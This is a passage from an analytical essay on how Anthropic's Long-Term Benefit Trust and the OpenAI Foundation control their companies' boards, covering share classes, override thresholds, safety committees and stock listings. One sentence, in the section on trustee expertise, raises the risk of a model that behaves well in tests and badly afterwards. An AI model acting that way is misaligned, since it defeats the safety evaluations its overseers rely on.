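The exception for conflicts of interest would not have helped the Trust much, as the third row shows. Amodei presumably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied vote would have failed anyway because three votes out of six are not a majority.

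Directors rarely split so neatly. Hastings might agree with the Amodeis about a model when Razavi does not. The six may never have tied on anything important between May and October. Still, managers who know they will win a tie have less reason to compromise before a vote.

The Trust could have ended this situation by electing a seventh director, though outsiders can't easily judge how hard that would have been. If a conflict of interest did make Kreps leave, similar conflicts may make him difficult to replace, because fewer experienced executives are free of business ties to Anthropic as it sells to more companies. But the seat stayed empty for at least four months, while Anthropic was preparing the listing that gave its founders their Class F share.

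It is unclear whether the Trust has since filled Kreps's seat. Reports on the listing name no successor, and the Reuters report on the October prospectus lists board roles for Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan but mentions no fourth Trust director. Stokel-Walker wrote on the day of the listing that the Trust could appoint four of seven directors, but he was describing its right to appoint them, which a vacancy doesn't affect.

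It is equally unclear whether the tie-break rule still exists. loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again immediately before the listing, and that amendment may have removed the rule. The reports on the new structure don't mention the rule.

Whether the tie-break survived matters more now that the fourth seat seems to need the nominating committee's consent. If that is the seat Kreps left, the committee could keep it empty by rejecting the Trust's candidates. If the tie-break still exists, the founders' side would then win every vote on which the two groups of directors disagreed. If it doesn't, those votes would deadlock, so the Trust's directors could still block a transfer or merger that needed the board's approval. They could not block actions that executives can take without a board vote, which may include releasing a model.

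### When the founders' share ends

According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. The Straits Times adds that the founders' successors also count toward this number and a transition period follows, so the share could outlast most of the founders' careers at Anthropic.

After that, Class A holders would elect the three directors outside the Trust's control, with one vote per share. The board would then have staggered terms, so the holders might not be able to replace all three at once. If each of the board's three groups included one of these directors, someone who bought most of the Class A stock would need three annual elections to fill all three seats.

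According to thezvi, the Class E and Class F stock expire together, but the Class T share has no end date. Once they expire, the Trust would have more influence over board elections than any other single party. thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. However, if the fourth seat still required the committee's consent, the Trust would still not have full control.

This order of events doesn't fit well with Anthropic's 2023 reasoning for phasing in the Trust's power, which was that checks become more important as a company's effects on society grow. thezvi expects the founders' share to last until well after the time when Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. If both expectations are right, the Trust will share power with the founders during the period it was designed for and gain its full power afterwards.

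### General good governance or AI safety?

thezvi argues that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In other words, its members are well suited to prevent the failures that can happen at any large company, such as self-dealing or a careless board, but less suited to judge whether a new AI system is dangerous.

The list of trustees supports this. The prospectus promises expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine, Bernanke and Shah clearly cover the last three, but none of the four trustees at the time of the prospectus was known mainly for work on the dangers of AI. Christiano, who had made AI safety his career, left the Trust, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Stokel-Walker. Cuéllar, who had helped lead California's working group on advanced AI models, had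 left by October.

Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, the Trust's directors, had all run large companies. Anthropic welcomed Kreps partly because his knowledge of data systems would help it build products for business customers, an ordinary commercial reason for choosing a director. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, left the board when Kreps joined. R&D World noted that Narasimhan's appointment came shortly after Anthropic launched products for medicine and the life sciences.

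The Trust and Anthropic have given other reasons for most of these choices, and some concern safety. Daniela Amodei praised Narasimhan for overseeing the approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. A drug company has to test a product that could cure some people and harm others, show the evidence to an outside regulator, and sometimes abandon the product after spending heavily on it. That process is closer to deciding whether to release a risky model than most technical work on AI is. Narasimhan now sits with Liddell on the board's safety and risk committee, so the Trust apparently chose both of its members.

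The trustees' fields also correspond to particular dangers. Fontaine served on the National Security Council, and Shah said the Trust wanted his help with AI's effects on global security. Daniela Amodei expected Bernanke to help Anthropic anticipate what AI would do to workers and economies. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense, and has written about how hard it is to reproduce research that relies on AI. That interest might lead Stubbs to ask whether a safety test would give the same result twice.

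These are good reasons if the main danger is that people misuse AI or that it disrupts society, but weaker ones if it is that a model behaves well in tests and badly afterwards, because spotting this takes specialized knowledge. The trustees could ask Anthropic for resources to hire independent experts, and one skilled adviser might help them more than another famous trustee. The Trust could also use the empty board seat to elect a director who has worked on AI safety, if the nominating committee would accept one.

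The vacancy also counts against the more favorable half of thezvi's verdict. Keeping a board at full strength takes no special knowledge of AI, and it is among the first things a good governance body should do. The Trust let its majority lapse in May 2026 and had not restored it five months later, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

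## OpenAI's nonprofit foundation

Unlike Anthropic, which added its Trust to an existing company, OpenAI began as a charity and later added a company. The history of its structure is therefore mostly about how much control the charity kept.

### From a charity to a company it controls

OpenAI's founders filed its *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) in Delaware on December 8, 2015, creating a non-stock corporation, which has no shares and so no stockholders to elect its board. The nonprofit exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity and not to advance "the private gain of any person", a phrase that Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes from the nonprofit's articles of incorporation. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than humans.

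The founders expected donations to pay for this, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. They soon learned that donations could never buy enough computing power. GPT-3, released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. In 2019 the board therefore created a for-profit company that could raise money from investors and reward employees with a share of its profits. The board capped what investors and employees could earn, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

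The nonprofit's board still managed this capped-profit company, and OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make money. OpenAI also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, so Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. The nonprofit still described its mission as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023.

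OpenAI told California that many investors had turned it down because it could not offer them conventional stock, and that those who did invest had made their funding conditional on a new structure. In December 2024, a year after Altman's dismissal and return, OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business, while the nonprofit would own some of the corporation's shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more say over the board than any other minority stockholder.

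Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already begun a review that October. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers, AI policy advocates and a former OpenAI employee, argued that the nonprofit's control was so important to its mission that giving it up would breach the board's duty to the public. On May 5, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Board chair Bret Taylor attributed the decision to civic leaders and to talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

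The board may also have had its own reasons. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit to defend against a takeover bid by Elon Musk.

The May announcement also ended the profit caps. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong developers. The nonprofit kept its power over the board, but it would receive ordinary shares in place of its claim to profits above the caps.

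A week later, Not For Private Gain objected that controlling the board would not be enough. The capped-profit company's operating agreement had put the mission first, but directors of a PBC only have to balance it against other interests, unless the charter requires more. OpenAI's restructuring, completed on October 28, 2025, met this objection for one kind of decision.

| | Who controls the business | What the nonprofit gets from it | What the business must put first |
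| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit, 2015 | The nonprofit runs everything itself | Nothing; it relies on donations | The mission |
| Capped-profit company, 2019 | The nonprofit's board | A small stake (reportedly about 2% in 2023) and all profits above the caps | The mission |
| Plan of December 2024 | The PBC's own board | A stake reportedly worth about $30 billion | Nothing; directors balance several interests |
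| Restructuring of October 2025 | A board that the nonprofit appoints | 26% of the shares and a warrant | The mission in safety and security decisions; otherwise nothing |

### Appointing directors and removing them

Jennings and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for about 20 commitments from OpenAI. OpenAI made these commitments to California in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025). It made similar ones to Delaware, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

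Under the California memorandum, the Foundation's board has "the sole power and authority" to appoint directors of OpenAI Group but only "the power and authority" to remove them. Delaware's announcement also uses "sole" for appointing directors but not for removing them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, however, reported that the nonprofit had the sole power to do both.

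According to Not For Private Gain, Article V of OpenAI's charter lets the company's stockholders, as well as the Foundation, remove directors. The stockholders need a two-thirds vote, and those other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Delaware's default rule would have protected the Foundation better, because normally only the class of shares that elected a director can remove that director without cause.

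Investors would struggle to use their power to remove directors. In October 2025 the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. If every share carried one vote and the Foundation opposed a removal, the investors seeking it would need about nine tenths of the other votes, and could not succeed without Microsoft. They could remove up to three directors in a year from a board of nine, which seems to be the current size. The Foundation alone would then choose the replacements, who might hold the same views as the directors they replaced.

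The chief executive may be harder to dismiss than a director. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Schizer found that bylaws adopted in October 2025 require a two-thirds vote of the company's non-employee directors to dismiss its chief executive, where a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. This is a trade newsletter's account of an analysis by one side's expert, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, six of the eight non-employee directors would have to agree, so any three could block Altman's dismissal. The Foundation could replace those three first, but only if its own board were willing.

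### Control without ordinary shares

The Foundation appoints directors through OpenAI's Class N stock. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation's 26% stake is separate common stock. Under the California memorandum, the Foundation keeps this power as long as it holds Class N stock, with no minimum for its other holdings. It could therefore sell its entire 26% stake and still appoint a new board.

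This also protects the Foundation's power when the company sells new shares. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* valued OpenAI at $852 billion in June 2026, and Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September. If both figures are right, the stake had fallen to about 23%, but the Foundation could still appoint every director.

The charter authorizes 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a blog post by an incorporation agent. The one share beyond 17,870,000,000 may well be the Class N share, since Bracy describes a single "special share".

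The Foundation's ordinary shares still give it some protection against the removal of directors it appoints. If it sold them all to investors who wanted to remove a director, those investors could reach two thirds of the vote without the Foundation's consent, and Microsoft's 27% would not be enough to block them. The Foundation would keep the right to appoint directors but would have a harder time keeping them in office.

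The California memorandum also requires the Foundation's written approval before OpenAI Group can:

- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the part of its charter that states the mission;
- agree to a sale of the company or of material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create or issue other stock that votes on the election of directors;
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

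The rule on other voting stock has an exception for Class B common stock issued in an acquisition or similar deal. The memorandum does not explain this exception, which is puzzling. If only the Foundation can elect directors, Class B stock should carry no vote for them and should not need an exception.

### What the attorneys general can do

These approval rights protect the Foundation from the company and its investors, but the Foundation's own board could still consent to a bad change, so California and Delaware wanted advance warning. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a charter amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its Class N stock. It must give the same notice before either organization moves its headquarters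 out of California. Delaware also receives advance notice of major governance changes.

The 21-day notice period starts only when the Foundation sends a notice that includes all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense, but the notice provisions do not give the state a veto. If Bonta disliked a change, he would have to persuade the Foundation to drop it or go to court, and 21 days is not long to prepare a case about a company worth close to a trillion dollars. Regular meetings might give him an earlier warning. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter.

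States rarely become this involved in a company's structure. Jennings's spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such cases usually concern the business activities of nonprofit hospitals (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*). The commitments give the two states specific terms to enforce. Without them, the states would have to argue about whether directors had been loyal to a mission as broad as benefiting humanity. Neither side can end the California memorandum without the other's consent, and a San Francisco court hears any dispute about it.

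### Deciding on safety without counting the money

OpenAI Group's directors normally have the same balancing duty as any PBC board, but the charter makes an exception for safety and security decisions. According to the memorandum with the California Attorney General, directors making those decisions may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help criminals break into hospital computers. Fixing this would take two months and cost $3 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the $3 billion against the danger and release the model anyway. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to count the $3 billion as a loss to stockholders when making this decision, though they can consider stockholders' financial interests when they later set the model's price.

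The rule is much stronger than the balancing duty, but its boundaries are unclear. Bracy notes that the charter does not define safety and security decisions, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the term. A decision to release a dangerous model surely counts, and decisions to give safety researchers less computing power or to campaign against a safety law might. Not For Private Gain criticizes the commitments for not explicitly extending the rule to lobbying.

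The rule stops directors from favoring stockholders, but they can still consider money if they sincerely believe the mission needs it. In his letter of May 2025, Altman wrote that making OpenAI's services available to all of humanity would take hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps trillions, and that doing so was the best way to fulfill the mission. A director who agreed could treat the lost $3 billion as a setback for humanity.

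### The committee that can halt a release

The Foundation has more direct power over individual models than Anthropic's Trust, which would have to persuade or replace directors. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a model's risks. It can also halt a release, even if the model has met OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

The committee's authority comes from a resolution the nonprofit's board adopted in September 2024 and from a contract in which OpenAI Group grants it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. Neither document is public, though OpenAI must give the contract to California's attorney general. The published commitments refer to "model development and deployment", so the committee can oversee how OpenAI trains and tests a model as well as whether it releases one. Outsiders do not know whether the company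 needs the committee's approval before starting a risky test or only has to answer questions afterwards.

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said that nobody had pushed back. This is more than outsiders have learned about any intervention by Anthropic's Trust, but he did not say which models were delayed, for how long, or how much the delays cost.

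The committee can halt only what it knows about, and its members are part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The Foundation can fix this without anyone's permission. It can afford its own experts, and the company must supply, free of charge, the staff and other resources the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

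### Nine people on two boards

The Foundation's power to replace directors is useful only if its own board can disagree with them. According to OpenAI, the Foundation had eight directors before July 2026, and all except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. In July, the Foundation added two bankers, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would also sit on OpenAI Group's board, but the Foundation announced that he would only observe it.

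If nobody has left since September, the Foundation has 11 directors, and nine of them also direct the company.

| Foundation director | Background | Role on OpenAI Group's board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bret Taylor | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | Chair |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Director |
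| Paul Nakasone | Former head of the National Security Agency | Director |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Head of Global Infrastructure Partners | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Former president of Sony Entertainment | Director |
| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of Nubank | Director |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | Director |
| Zico Kolter | Professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | Non-voting observer |
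| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Non-voting observer |

OpenAI says sharing directors avoids "fragmented governance". This claim has some merit, because Anthropic's trustees depend on what the company tells them, while nine of the Foundation's directors attend the board meetings of OpenAI's for-profit company, read its papers and can question its managers.

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to judge themselves when deciding whether to replace it. If all 11 voted and a simple majority decided, replacing the board would take six votes. Even if Kolter and Christiano both voted to replace it, at least four votes would have to come from people who sit on the company's board. Altman also votes on who sits on the company's board, which supervises him.

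*Not For Private Gain* goes further, arguing that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, their power to appoint the company's board would chiefly protect them from large stockholders such as Microsoft. That power is meant to protect the mission from investors, but it would then keep the people in charge from being replaced, whether or not they served the mission.

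OpenAI promised the states that directors who serve on both boards would receive yearly training on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. It may help directors notice a conflict, but they still have to overrule, as members of one board, a decision they made as members of the other.

### What Kolter and Christiano add

The conditions of the restructuring require Kolter, as chair of the safety committee, to sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they see about safety and security. He therefore knows much of what the company's directors know without owing a duty to its stockholders.

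Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He also works for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. He was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Trust, so he has now served on the bodies responsible for the company's purpose at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

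Neither man can vote on the company's board. They matter most on the safety committee, where a vote can halt a release, but the commitments require only the committee's chair to stay off the company's board. The two men are the only directors who serve on the Foundation's board alone, so directors who serve on both boards would outnumber them on any committee of five or more.

OpenAI had a year to give the Foundation a second director who did not sit on the company's board. Delaware's wording is that the Foundation would have "at least two directors" of this kind, and Kolter and Christiano clearly satisfy it. Whether Christiano's appointment satisfies California's version is less clear, because that memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit). Christiano counts if "current" meant at the deadline. If it meant October 2025, one of the directors serving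 then had to leave the company's board, and none appears to have done so.

The difference matters because moving an existing director would have left eight people serving on both boards, whereas adding Christiano left nine. But he probably knows more about AI safety than any director OpenAI could have moved, so the Foundation may have gained more by adding him than it would have by following the stricter reading.

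Most of the company's directors must be independent, but its board decides which of them are. Altman is the only director who is an employee. Vélez and Vince run companies that are large enough OpenAI customers to be profiled on its website. According to Not For Private Gain, most of the directors have business ties to OpenAI or investments in the sector that could affect their judgment. Being a customer is a weaker tie than owning shares, but a bank that has built its products on ChatGPT would not want a long halt to new models.

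### A charity whose wealth depends on the share price

The Foundation's directors are responsible for spending its money well, and nearly all of that money seems to come from OpenAI shares. On a $200 billion stake, a delay that lowered the share price by 5% would cost the Foundation $10 billion on paper. By comparison, in March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. A conscientious director might think of the medical research the $10 billion could have funded.

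OpenAI presents this link as an advantage. Altman wrote that the nonprofit's resources will grow with the company, "so it can do even more". The Foundation has committed $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. Without shares, it would have had to ask donors or the company for that money. Owning shares also makes the Foundation less dependent on the company it oversees. Anthropic's trustees have no stake to bias them, but they have to ask Anthropic for the resources to check its work.

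The argument works well when growth also advances the mission. The states evidently did not trust it when the two conflict, since they insisted that directors ignore stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, the rule, read literally, forbids directors to consider its $200 billion stake when they decide whether a model is safe to release. Directors may still lawfully consider the Foundation's wealth in other business decisions.

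Critics worry most about the warrant, which gives the Foundation more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold. Not For Private Gain argues that this encourages the Foundation to favor speed when the public needs caution, and that it could bias the safety committee. OpenAI says the number of extra shares depends on the price at the end of 15 years. This weakens the argument about speed, because a quick gain that later disappeared would earn the Foundation no extra shares.

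However, the warrant also rewards risk. Suppose a cautious strategy would certainly raise the share price ninefold, while a reckless one would have an even chance of raising it eighteenfold or wiping the company out. The Foundation's ordinary shares would be worth the same on average under either strategy, but the warrant would pay nothing under the cautious one and have an even chance of paying a great deal under the reckless one. This gives the Foundation a reason to take gambles that a charity wanting AGI to benefit humanity should avoid.

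The stake could affect the Foundation's grants too. For example, Not For Private Gain says the Foundation could be reluctant to fund safety research that might uncover expensive problems in OpenAI's models. The Foundation might also prefer job training that teaches people to use ChatGPT. Public Citizen, a consumer group, doubted that a larger stake was the solution. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the states to reject a plan for a $100 billion stake and argued that OpenAI's combined organizations had clearly functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

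The Foundation has a financial interest in OpenAI even if none of its directors do. It could reduce this conflict by gradually selling its other shares while keeping its Class N stock, and investing the money elsewhere. It would keep control, because the Class N stock carries the power to appoint directors, and it could still fund its grants. However, it would lose some of its protection against investors who wanted to remove its directors, and it would still hold the warrant. OpenAI describes the Foundation as likely to be the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success, which does not suggest that a large sale is coming.

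### Plans for a stock market listing

A listing would make shares easier to sell and put a public price on the Foundation's wealth every trading day. Altman told reporters in October 2025 that a listing was "the most likely path" for the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). OpenAI submitted a confidential draft prospectus to US regulators in June 2026 but had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). By November it was preparing to list in 2027, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he had "never felt more confident" about the business (Ryan, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*).

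The mood had changed by early December. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), a Turkish report that draws on Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion in November, roughly 20% below its internal target. OpenAI still planned to list in 2027 but had set no date. Brockman told employees that going public would bring closer scrutiny of its business results, and that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months. That instruction fits poorly with safety work that takes years to produce results or never does.

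Bracy writes that OpenAI would be the first company under a charity's control to go public. Her coalition of more than 50 organizations has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, to make OpenAI explain to investors what the Foundation's control could cost them. Full disclosure might lower the share price, but it would also make it harder for investors to complain later that they weren't warned about the mission.

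The California commitments would hold OpenAI to a stricter standard than Anthropic on who can serve on the nominating committee. Anthropic uses its status as a controlled company to put a founder on its committee. OpenAI has promised to appoint only independent directors to its committee, so it could not do the same even if an exchange allowed it.

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's approval right will survive a listing. The Class N powers look safer because nobody can weaken them in the charter without the Foundation's consent and 21 days' notice to California. The committee's right to halt a release depends on the unpublished contract. The Foundation must tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period. Future stockholders may not learn the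 contract's terms unless OpenAI files it with its prospectus.

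## Who can take the power away

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board and the OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's, but either could lose that power without breaking the law. The Trust is subject to an override, a procedure that lets others change or end a purpose body's power over the board without its consent. The Foundation apparently isn't, but its own directors could vote to give up the power.

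### Six routes

Delaware's default rules guard some of the routes much better than others.

| Route | Who must agree by default | Can the purpose body block it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amend the charter | The board, a majority of the voting stock, and a majority of any class whose special rights the change harms | Yes, if it holds the whole class |
| Amend the trust agreement | Whoever the agreement names | Only if the agreement says so |
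| Convert or transfer the special share | The holder, within any limits in the charter | Yes, unless the share converts automatically |
| Merge the company into another | The board and a majority of the voting stock | Not through its share, unless the charter gives it a vote |
| Enlarge the board | Whoever can set the number of directors | Only if the charter fixes the number or protects the body's majority |
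| Surrender the share | The holder | The decision is its own |

Under Section 242 of Delaware's corporation law, if a charter amendment would harm the special rights of one class of stock, the holders of that class vote on it separately, even if the charter gives them no vote on anything else. A trust that holds the only share in its class can therefore block the amendment by itself. In a 2024 case about Fox and Snap, Delaware's Supreme Court limited this protection to rights that belong specifically to the class, and a right to elect four directors is plainly one of those.

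A merger can get around the class vote on charter amendments. When one company merges into another, its special shares may turn into cash or ordinary stock of the new company. Delaware courts don't treat that as a charter amendment, so the class vote doesn't apply unless the charter extends it to mergers. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), preferred stockholders kept their vote on a merger because their charter covered changes "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Without similar wording, a purpose body has to rely on its directors to reject the deal.

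### The override that Anthropic announced

Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that stockholders could overrule the Trust. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the Trust and the company all used the same three procedures for important changes:

- the trustees and the stockholders agree;
- the trustees and the directors agree, but only until the Trust can elect a majority of the board;
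- a supermajority of stockholders acts without the trustees.

The second procedure ends once the trustees have chosen most of the board they would be negotiating with. The third, the override, requires a supermajority, but neither the lawyers nor the company said how large it had to be.

Anthropic said it wanted the Trust to withstand "end runs while the stakes are high", but also thought that few people get such a design right on the first try. The required supermajority would therefore grow as the Trust gained seats, because by then the company would have more experience and more to lose from a bad change.

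In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, AI Lab Watch replied that nobody could judge the override without knowing the percentages and who held the votes. If Amazon and Google owned much of the stock, a few investors who cared about profit might reach a supermajority easily. Stockholders might not even need to vote, because trustees who expected to lose their powers could avoid doing anything stockholders disliked. The post also argued that publishing a percentage would have little downside for Anthropic, so the company had probably withheld it because it looked bad.

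### The Transfer Approval Threshold

In mid-2024 the same writer obtained a copy of the charter, which had been available from the State of Delaware all along. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that changing the Class T provisions, or the rule for amending them, required approval from three quarters of the board and a stockholder vote that met the "Transfer Approval Threshold".

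There were two ways to meet the threshold. One required separate approval from three groups: the founders, the holders of Series A preferred stock (the company's 2021 investors) and the holders of all other voting preferred stock. The other counted all votes together except those of Class T. Both became harder to meet one year after the "Final Phase-In Date", the date on which the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. That date was to be May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising condition was met first, so the date fell in November 2024 and the harder requirements took effect in November 2025.

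Suppose the Trust's directors delay a profitable model for a year, and angry stockholders want to take away the Trust's seats. The table applies Anthropic's percentages to a hypothetical company with 1,000 votes.

| Group | Votes it holds | Needed before November 2025 | Needed from November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders' common stock | 200 | 101 (a majority) | 150 (75%) |
| Series A preferred | 100 | 51 (a majority) | 50 (at least half) |
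| Other voting preferred | 600 | 301 (a majority) | 450 (75%) |
| Other common stock | 100 | None | None |
| Total, if each group approves | 1,000 | 453 | 650 |
| Alternative: votes from any holders | 1,000 | 750 (75%) | 850 (85%) |

Under the earlier rule, 453 votes, less than half, could be enough. AI Lab Watch wrote that Anthropic's talk of large supermajorities was "odd and misleading" if it referred to this rule.

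Under the later rule, the founders could by themselves stop the Trust from losing its power. Without them the three-group method fails, and everyone else has only 800 of the 850 votes that the alternative requires. A single later investor with 151 votes could also stop it, because the rest of that group would have 449 votes and the rest of the company 849, too few for either method. The Series A holders could not, since the others could reach 850 votes without them. This matters because Anthropic's 2021 investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI safety, according to a comment on *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*.

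The founders would lose their veto if their stock carried 150 votes or fewer, because everyone else could then reach the 850-vote threshold. Amazon and Google probably mattered less than AI Lab Watch had feared, because the threshold excluded non-voting preferred stock, and strategic partners now mainly hold Anthropic's non-voting Class N stock.

The stockholders would then need the votes of three quarters of the board, which means six of the seven directors. Even if all three directors not elected by the Trust voted for the change, three of the Trust's four would also have to vote for it. The Trust could replace any of its own directors who seemed likely to do so.

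After studying the shareholdings further, AI Lab Watch tentatively called the threshold "super reasonable". The suspicion that Anthropic was hiding a weak rule therefore looks partly mistaken, at least for the charter after November 2025, though the rule before then was quite weak.

### A lock on the charter and a key in the trust agreement

Even with a supermajority and the board's approval, stockholders may still have needed the Trust's consent. AI Lab Watch noticed another clause that seemed to forbid Anthropic from disempowering the Class T holder as long as the stock existed, but thought this reading "seems crazy". It is less strange in light of section 242, which gives the holder a vote on harmful amendments anyway.

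loops reached a similar conclusion about the charter in force in October 2026. It contained no way for other stockholders to override the Trust. It did allow Class T stock to become ordinary common stock, but only if the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes all agreed. The trustees therefore couldn't give up their power on their own, even if managers talked them into it.

loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement. This would work because a trust agreement can tell trustees what to do with the share. If it obliges them to convert Class T stock once enough stockholders have voted, they have to consent, and the charter's protection stops mattering. Morley and colleagues said that the documents shared one set of procedures, so the charter's percentages are a reasonable guess at what the trust agreement required. They are still a guess.

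Anthropic kept the agreement private for more than three years, though it could have published the amendment rule without revealing any trade secrets. Meta's Oversight Board also has a trust behind it, but a document published by the Board (2023) quotes that trust's amendment rule. The trustees need the consent of Meta and of a corporate trustee to change the trust, so Meta can refuse a change but can't impose one.

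When Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus on October 26, outsiders had several questions about the override:

- What percentage does it require, and whose stock counts?
- Do stockholders need a reason, such as misconduct by the trustees?
- Can they only replace the trustees, or can they abolish the Trust?
- Who can call the vote, and how much warning do the trustees get?

There was also a separate voting agreement. According to loops, the charter implies that the Trust is a party to it, so the agreement could commit the trustees to choosing directors in a particular way. Such a promise could weaken the Trust without any override. loops didn't claim that such a promise exists, only that outsiders couldn't rule it out.

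The 2024 charter protected the Trust against some of the other ways of taking its power away. AI Lab Watch first suspected that Anthropic could weaken the Trust by rewriting the article on the board's composition, then concluded that the clause protecting Class T prevented this. The Trust also kept its majority when the board grew to seven seats. The protection against a takeover was weaker. Anthropic had to give the Trust only five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the total votes. If notice arrived on a Thursday evening, the trustees would have at most three working days to understand the deal and decide whether to replace directors who supported it.

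### Founders and employees after the listing

The November 2026 listing changed who could use the override. The old threshold counted two groups of preferred stockholders, but in the listed company, holders of different classes of common stock have the votes. One close reader of the prospectus concluded that the founders and employees together can now overrule the Trust. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the employees' Class E stock votes on "specified protections".

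Suppose the Trust's directors dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive and the founders want to end the Trust's power. Four of the seven founders can normally direct the Class F share, but some of their decisions need a larger majority, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an article that reads like a machine translation. Ending the Trust's power may be one of those decisions. The founders would also have to win over enough of the employees who hold Class E stock. They apparently wouldn't need the trustees' support, or any outside investor's unless they split among themselves.

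Popular AI and Libnanews describe who votes but don't establish how many Class E votes an override takes. Libnanews says only that Class T has its own conditions for amendment. If those conditions require a bare majority of Class E, Anthropic's managers might win the vote during a tense week by appealing to staff. Winning 85% would be much harder, because most Class E votes belong to employees who have pledged stock to charity. Those employees may be more willing than investors to accept a costly delay, but they also work for the founders, and most would have other stock to think about.

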